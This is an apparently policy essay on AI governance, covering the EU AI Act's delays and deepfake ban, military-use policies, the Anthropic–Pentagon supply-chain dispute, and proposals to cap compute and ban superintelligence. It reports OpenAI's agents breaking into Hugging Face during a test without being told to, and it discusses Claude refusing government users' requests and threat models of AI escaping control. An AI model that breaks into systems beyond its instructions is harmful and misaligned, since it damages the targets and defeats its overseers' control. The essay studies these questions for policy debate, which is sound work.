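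Harm can also occur before a model has any application. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when no customer had chosen a high-risk use. I think this shows conclusively that use-based rules aren't enough on their own. It doesn't show that the EU's model rules are good, since any fixed computing threshold goes out of date. Rules for models also can't replace the use-based tiers, because a perfectly safe model could still judge asylum claims poorly.

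### Is the 2026 delay erosion?

In 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus package postponed the AI Act's duties for Annex III uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and its duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The practical case for delay was strong. The technical standards explaining how companies could comply were late. Fifteen months after the deadline for appointing regulators, Austria, Belgium and Croatia still hadn't done so, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report. But large European companies had also lobbied for a pause, and nobody had found that hiring software was less likely to discriminate than legislators had feared.

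A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, although systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. The delay therefore gives companies another 16 months to sell systems that may never have to meet the standard. The Act's ban on live face recognition by police already applies, but its requirement for approval of some face recognition searches of recorded footage does not.

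I still consider the delay mostly a practical adjustment, because the main duties remain and the new dates are fixed. The Commission had first proposed that the duties start once standards were available, or by a final deadline at the latest. Another postponement in 2027 for the same reasons would look much more like a weakening of the rules.

The Omnibus also tightened the Act, which since 2 December 2026 has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the requirement that consent be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". The ban followed an outcry over images made with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

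The EU's ban on AI nudification apps combines two approaches to regulation: it forbids a specific use, and it bars providers from selling general systems in the EU without adequate safeguards against that use (Kitson 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, said he wanted to tackle the technology "instead of reprimanding platforms", according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes*. An image generator can't detect from a photograph whether the person in it has consented, so a cautious provider may block intimate images of all real people.

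Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*. UA.News reports that a German think tank found nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU still accessible that day. One day is too short to judge a ban, but a recruiter's misuse of a general chatbot will be much harder to detect than these websites, which are easy to find and have an obvious main purpose.

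### Company bans on military use

The AI Act doesn't apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Armed forces still have to obey the laws of war, but some of the most specific limits on military AI have come from the companies that supply it.

OpenAI's usage policy once banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". In January 2024 the company removed the military clause but kept a rule against using its services to develop or use weapons. It said the blanket ban prevented useful work, such as helping a Pentagon research agency secure open-source software. The objection was reasonable, but a narrow exception for cyber defence would have met it. By December 2024 OpenAI had agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons company, on defences against drones.

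In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. In response, Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in AI amid growing global competition, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Google kept a general commitment to international law and human rights.

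Google justified its change by citing rivals, not by addressing the harm that the pledge was meant to prevent, so the change looks more like erosion than OpenAI's first one does. Outsiders could see that both companies had changed their wording, but they couldn't stop them. Employees had been the most effective inspectors at Google because they knew about the contract, but by 2025 their objections were no longer enough.

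### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to keep a much narrower limit. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and had their own version, Claude Gov, from March 2025. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The terms excluded two uses, "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

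In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing laws were not written to address what AI makes possible. For example, American agencies have bought people's location data from brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such records on a huge scale. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

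The Pentagon's main argument was that a private company shouldn't have a veto over lawful military decisions. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty during operations (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

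If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed less about the two uses than about who would decide borderline cases. What a promise to stay within the law permits can also change. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, which already requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not require a person to approve each strike.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The first threat implied that the company was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business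 with it. In early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., and the courts disagreed. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how both rulings can stand.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. appeals court, 25 September |
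|---|---|---|
| Whose actions the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, it wasn't a saboteur | Yes, even without bad intent |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did the procedural errors matter? | Yes | No |
| Result | Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked the broad measures | The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its supply chain |

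The legal difference explains only part of the conflict, because the judges also interpreted the government's motives differently. Lin had good evidence for her interpretation. The day after the Pentagon completed its designation, Emil Michael, the official who had written its risk assessment, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. The government also kept working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

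The appeals court's majority gave more weight to the possibility that Claude would refuse an order. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In one case, a health agency was using the public version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation. In the California case, however, nobody contested that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to that use.

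The worry has some basis, because an unexpected refusal in battle could get people killed. But it applies to any model trained to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought both laws required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

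In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). So as December begins, Lin's order still blocks the wider boycott, but the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own contracts. Contractors have to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

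Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said that Anthropic forbade battlefield management and weapons development. Those prohibitions are much broader than the two exclusions in the court record, and he didn't explain the difference.

### When the state is the user

Anthropic had almost no way to enforce the limit it was defending. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it can't see the military's prompts and can't change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government eventually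 dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model.

Anthropic would therefore have learned of a breach only from an insider, a contractor or the press. Even asking how Claude was used carried a risk. When an executive reportedly questioned its role in one operation, the Pentagon cited the remark as a reason for distrust.

Training is the only control that stays with a model after delivery, because a model can learn to refuse a task no matter who asks. But the appeals court treated the possibility of such refusals as part of the security risk. The ruling could let the government exclude other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operations, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Companies that sell to the military now have a reason to prefer limits they can't enforce, or no limits.

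An AI company can close an ordinary customer's account, but when the customer is the military, the government holds a copy of the model, keeps its use secret and can punish the supplier. Anthropic told the court that reinstating the government's measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. It could afford to refuse, and it went public in November in one of the largest listings in history, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller supplier might not survive the same treatment.

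One company's refusal also doesn't stop the military from using another company's model. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge because OpenAI is Anthropic's competitor.

The EU's rule on live face recognition, by contrast, constrains the state by requiring the police to get approval from a judge or another independent authority. Congress could similarly constrain the Pentagon by writing the two exclusions into law, which would apply whichever supplier it chose. An independent person with a security clearance would still need access to the military's records to check that it was obeying the law.

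## Could general or superhuman AI be banned while narrow AI stays legal?

Anthropic could write limits into a contract, but once the Pentagon had a copy of Claude, the company couldn't see how the military used it. Some researchers and campaigners would avoid this problem by preventing anyone from building the most powerful systems. They would allow narrow AI, and usually today's general models too, but block development toward superintelligence.

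### Aguirre's three properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sorts AI systems by three properties:

- Autonomy: the system carries out long tasks or takes real-world actions with little supervision. A self-driving car has it, and GPT-4 doesn't.
- Generality: it handles many kinds of task, including ones its developers never trained it for. GPT-4 does, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, doesn't.
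- Intelligence: it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. AlphaFold does, and GPT-4 doesn't.

Aguirre calls systems that lack at least one of these "tool AI" and thinks people can manage them. A system strong in all three could replace people altogether. He wants to keep the "gates" closed to such systems, though his detailed rules are milder than that phrase suggests.

| System | Before training | Before release |
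|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on the risk, and may include a safety case |
| Strong in two | Register with the national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Get a safety plan approved | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and a kill switch nobody can remove |
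| Any system above the computing caps | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough. The caps are 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations per second for running a model. Lifting them would take an international agreement. Below the caps, a company could legally build a system with all three properties if a regulator approved its plan.

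Aguirre relies on liability to discourage this. The makers of such a system would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if nobody had been careless, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Makers of weak, narrow or passive systems could avoid the stricter rule by getting a safety case approved.

*Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, argues that people would lose little under such a ban because tool AI can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". Some of the most capable scientific systems are already narrow, and biologists with excellent tools don't need a machine that replaces them. The chapter accepts that some cures would arrive later and calls this "a real cost".

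The campaign group ControlAI wants outright prohibitions. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, would ban superintelligence for 20 years, along with AI that improves other AI or can break out of its developers' control. All frontier development would go through one international body. Aguirre endorses that plan too, but thinks it needs even more political will than his own plan does. ControlAI has also asked British politicians to sign a statement that specialised AI helps science and public services while superintelligence threatens security. More than 100 had signed by the end of 2025.

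### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Four of its staff, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. These are its main limits and exemptions:

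| Article | Provision |
|---|---|
| II and IV(1) | Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations, or train an existing model further with more than 10^23 |
| IV(2) | Training above 10^22 needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only techniques on an approved list |
| IV(3) | Training below 10^22 needs no approval |
| IV(4) | Allows "specific carveouts for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology", even above 10^24 |
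| V | Clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be in declared, monitored sites |
| VIII(1) | Restricts research that would greatly improve or cheapen the training of general-purpose AI, move training out of monitored sites or produce better AI chips |
| VIII(2) | Research on particular applications "that does not advance general cognitive capabilities" is "permitted and encouraged" |

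MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 keeps the same thresholds. They are low enough that the Chinese company DeepSeek couldn't legally train its V3 model again, because the training used about 3 × 10^24 operations. People could still use the existing model.

The Director-General, who heads the treaty's technical body, would judge whether an activity is safe enough to exempt. The United States and China could each veto the exemption. A division of the same body would decide which research is unrestricted, which needs monitoring and which is banned.

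An alternative version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, requires two-thirds of a 15-member council to approve an exemption. It was published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders. Under this version, ten countries could approve a medical model even if the United States objected. Under the November draft, China could block an American medical model by itself, whether it feared superintelligence or just a commercial rival.

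### Can a rule tell narrow from general?

The MIRI draft mostly avoids having to distinguish narrow AI from general AI. A model's purpose doesn't matter if training it takes fewer than 10^22 operations. Aguirre says AlphaFold used a hundred-thousandth of the computing that GPT-4 did, which would be roughly 2% of that threshold. General models that already exist could also keep running. The distinction matters mainly when a developer wants an exemption or a researcher wants to know whether a project is legal.

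The line between narrow and general AI is also hardest to draw in those cases. Driving looks like a narrow task, but Aguirre notes that doing it reliably takes extensive knowledge of the world. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road should expect a child to follow. Suppose a car company asks to train a model on enormous amounts of text and video because its cars need this kind of common sense. The product would be narrow, but the model inside it could be as general as a chatbot. Article IV(4) would let the Director-General approve a supervised training run above the cap. The exemption would then depend on the company never using the model for anything else.

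The MIRI draft's definition of superintelligence, which covers any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, wouldn't help an inspector. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* objects to definitions of this kind because a law has to apply before the harm, and nobody would be left to enforce it after extinction. The draft avoids this problem by treating any unauthorised development above its computing limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so in practice the ban applies to the amount of computing used.

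The same lawyer expects companies to exploit a compute cap, much as multinationals stay just within tax law. The post instead proposes banning precursor capabilities, such as autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception. It cites the "significant quantities" of plutonium and highly enriched uranium as a model of precision, but those are only targets for detecting losses, and a country may legally own tonnes of either material.

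Banning precursors would target the danger more directly, but some dangerous abilities consist of ordinary ones. To copy itself, a model has to rent a server, move files, install software and pay the bill, and a business might want an AI system administrator to do all of these. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do. Developers can test only a finished model, which somebody may then steal or feel pressure to release.

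Compute caps and model tests work better together. A cap can stop a training run before it starts, and tests of finished models can show whether the cap is too high. Article XIII of the draft provides for such tests.

### How quickly does a compute cap erode?

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years, a developer could stay within a fixed cap on operations and train a model that would originally have needed 27 times the cap. If the number fell by a factor of six each year, that multiple would be 216.

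The threefold figure comes from a 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and colleagues of language models from 2012 to 2023. Their uncertainty range is about 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Sixfold is slightly above that range, but the analysis covered only the first stage of training. Developers have since improved models a lot through later stages of training and by giving models longer to work on each answer. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold in January 2025.

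The table applies three rates to MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations. The last column is for a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft leaves unmonitored. With today's methods, that cluster would need about two years to reach the cap.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the cap buys after 3 years, in today's operations | Time until it buys what 10^27 does today | Time for 16 H100s to match a model trained at today's cap, after 3 years |
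|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.8 × 10^24 | 11.8 years | 125 days |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | 6.3 years | 27 days |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.9 years | 3 days |

At the middle rate, therefore, in a little over six years MIRI's cap would allow as much as Aguirre's much higher cap allows now. The last column shows a more serious problem, because a lower cap doesn't help if inspectors can't see the chips.

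This is MIRI's main reason for restricting research as well as computing. If the restrictions halved the pace of progress, the middle row would be close to the top one. There is also some evidence that a low cap would lose its effect more slowly than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, attributes most of the measured gain to methods that help large models much more than small ones.

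The other remedy is to lower the cap. To hold the permitted level of ability steady for three years, the cap would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 operations at the threefold rate, or to 4.6 × 10^21 at the sixfold rate, which is less than half the level at which monitoring now begins. A medical model and a chatbot use the same kind of operations, so each cut would also put more harmless projects above the cap, and more of the permitted work would depend on exemptions.

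Lowering the cap also takes a decision. The Director-General could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. Scher and colleagues present this requirement as protection against pressure to loosen the rules, but it makes tightening them equally hard, and a cap that nobody changes becomes looser in effect every year. The methyl bromide exemptions worked the opposite way, because a grower who did nothing lost the exemption. It would be better for the cap to fall automatically each year unless both countries voted to stop it.

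Aguirre would also let an international agency raise or lower his caps. He admits that a limit on computing "would not be a useful one for very long" if computing needs fell as fast as they have in image recognition, by a factor of 2.5 a year.

### Why tools turn into agents

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people won't be satisfied with AI that only gives advice. An agent is more useful because it doesn't have to wait for a person to act on each recommendation. It can also become more capable by choosing which experiments to run and which data to collect. Companies that keep a person in charge of every step will tend to lose to less restrictive competitors.

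In 2016 Google's subsidiary DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for the company's data centres, and human operators applied them. The operators found this too much work, and by 2018 the system controlled the cooling directly, though people could take over.

The pressure to skip human checks grows as AI gets faster. Suppose a job has 30 steps, and the AI needs one minute for each while a person needs ten minutes to check it. The job takes five and a half hours with the checks and half an hour without them. If a faster model needs only six seconds per step, the job still takes about five hours with the checks, but only three minutes without them.

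In March 2025 Aguirre described autonomy as an area where AI still lagged. By 2026 companies were selling autonomous AI, such as Anthropic's tier for penetration testers, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face without being told to. These examples are better evidence of what AI companies can supply than of how many ordinary businesses have given work to agents.

Gwern's argument is a bigger problem for Aguirre than for MIRI. Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if somebody could easily make it so, and he concedes that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that can't easily be made autonomous. Taken literally, his definition would put many of today's best models in the tier for systems with all three properties, even if their makers sold them only as advisers. Under a looser definition, a customer could use a short program to turn a legal tool into an agent. Strict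 liability gives companies a reason to keep a person in charge only if the expected damages exceed the money they would save by removing that person.

The MIRI draft doesn't ban agents. Connecting an existing model to a web browser and telling it to carry out a task involves no training, so none of the training thresholds apply. This makes the line between banned and legal AI easier to maintain, but it leaves the risks of today's agents largely to other laws.

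### Does permitted research lead to forbidden systems?

The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's general language models, began as research on an application. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

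Under Article VIII, better machine translation would be legal, but a large general gain in efficiency would not. In 2017, nobody could have been sure which of these the transformer would be. The American policy on dangerous pathogens has the same difficulty, because it also makes researchers predict their results. A researcher who discovered a banned efficiency gain by accident would have to report it to a national agency, which would try to contain it. That could work for a discovery that takes a large laboratory to use, but a short equation is easy to leak.

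Most application research wouldn't have this effect. A better set of labelled X-rays helps a model find tumours and does little for anything else. Projects that improve the learning method itself are the difficult cases, and the draft could reasonably restrict them even when their first use is medical, though this would slow progress in medicine too.

### Enforcing the ban at home

The draft would give each government 120 days to find the chips in its own country. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with the power of about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find, though their own threshold is 16. For smaller clusters, governments would rely on sales records, compulsory reporting and whistleblowers.

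Researchers are harder to count than chips. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000, by the draft's estimate, but some 70,000 people attend the top conferences. The draft suggests interviews, checks on where people work, and auditors placed inside some organisations. Opponents can fairly object that this gives governments new ways to watch and punish scientists. American courts might also reject it. The United States treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates free speech.

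Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous for liberty, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. This is a good answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it won't persuade someone who is sure of the monitoring and unsure that superintelligence will arrive.

Military data centres are the weakest point. The draft would allow lighter inspections at sensitive sites, with less access for foreign inspectors. Governments would insist on this, but checks would then be weakest where a secret project would be most likely. A defence ministry that wouldn't accept limits from its own supplier also seems unlikely to accept them from a rival's inspectors.

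Allowing useful AI would also let a country that broke the agreement build banned systems sooner. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The draft keeps both so that people can go on using AI, which means a country that broke the agreement would already have much of what it needed. Civilian uranium enrichment plants create the same kind of risk. A country that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. If it refused, the draft would allow other countries to sabotage or bomb the clusters as a last resort.

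### Is the danger great enough?

Somebody could accept all of these practical objections and still want to try a cap, because even one that fails after six years provides six years to prepare. It is also possible to be sure that the cap would hold and oppose it because of the benefits people would lose. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how dangerous superintelligence is and how much good it would do.

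A ban could forgo very large benefits. A more capable general system might find cures that no narrow tool would, or help people defend against a new virus. Aguirre answers that if people wait until such a system is safe, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". That may be true of a short delay, but Scher and colleagues want to be ready for a halt that lasts decades. About 60 million people die each year, so more than a billion would die during a 20-year ban, although superintelligence would not have saved most of them.

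If general or superhuman AI would save 10 million lives a year, a 20-year ban would result in 200 million deaths that the AI would have prevented. Preventing a 2.5% chance of human extinction would save about the same number of lives on average, counting only people alive today. If the ban removed only half the danger, the chance of extinction would have to be at least 5% for the ban to be worthwhile. The threshold is lower if tool AI can find most of the same cures, and much lower if future generations count.

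Many AI researchers put the danger above these thresholds. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity, which changed almost everything, but over decades. After a method is invented, companies still have to build products and reorganise their work, and safety rules slow this down further in risky fields such as medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people to have time to adapt. They also expect ordinary precautions, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access, to keep AI under control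 even if it becomes very capable.

They also object to restricting the technology on practical grounds. The knowledge needed to build powerful models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so a ban would need ever more intrusive enforcement. A ban would also concentrate AI in a few organisations, where one failure could affect everyone, and leave society unprepared if the ban failed. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents, whichever model is involved. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder to build a virus, whether or not the person building it uses AI.

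Scher and colleagues support better defences but doubt that they would be enough. Some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may always take fewer resources than defending against them. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have the advantage for a while. The rush to fix software flaws in 2026 supports the point about a temporary advantage, because defenders seemed likely to lose their lead before they had fixed the most serious flaws. But it also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because defenders found many of the flaws with a powerful general model, which a stricter ban might have prevented anyone from building.

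The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't settle the argument either. OpenAI's agents got past the ordinary precautions that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, but people then discovered, contained and investigated the attack, much as they would after any other industrial accident. They might not get that chance with a superintelligent system. Resilience works for harms that leave enough of society intact to recover, so the case for a ban rests mainly on the chance of a harm from which society couldn't recover.
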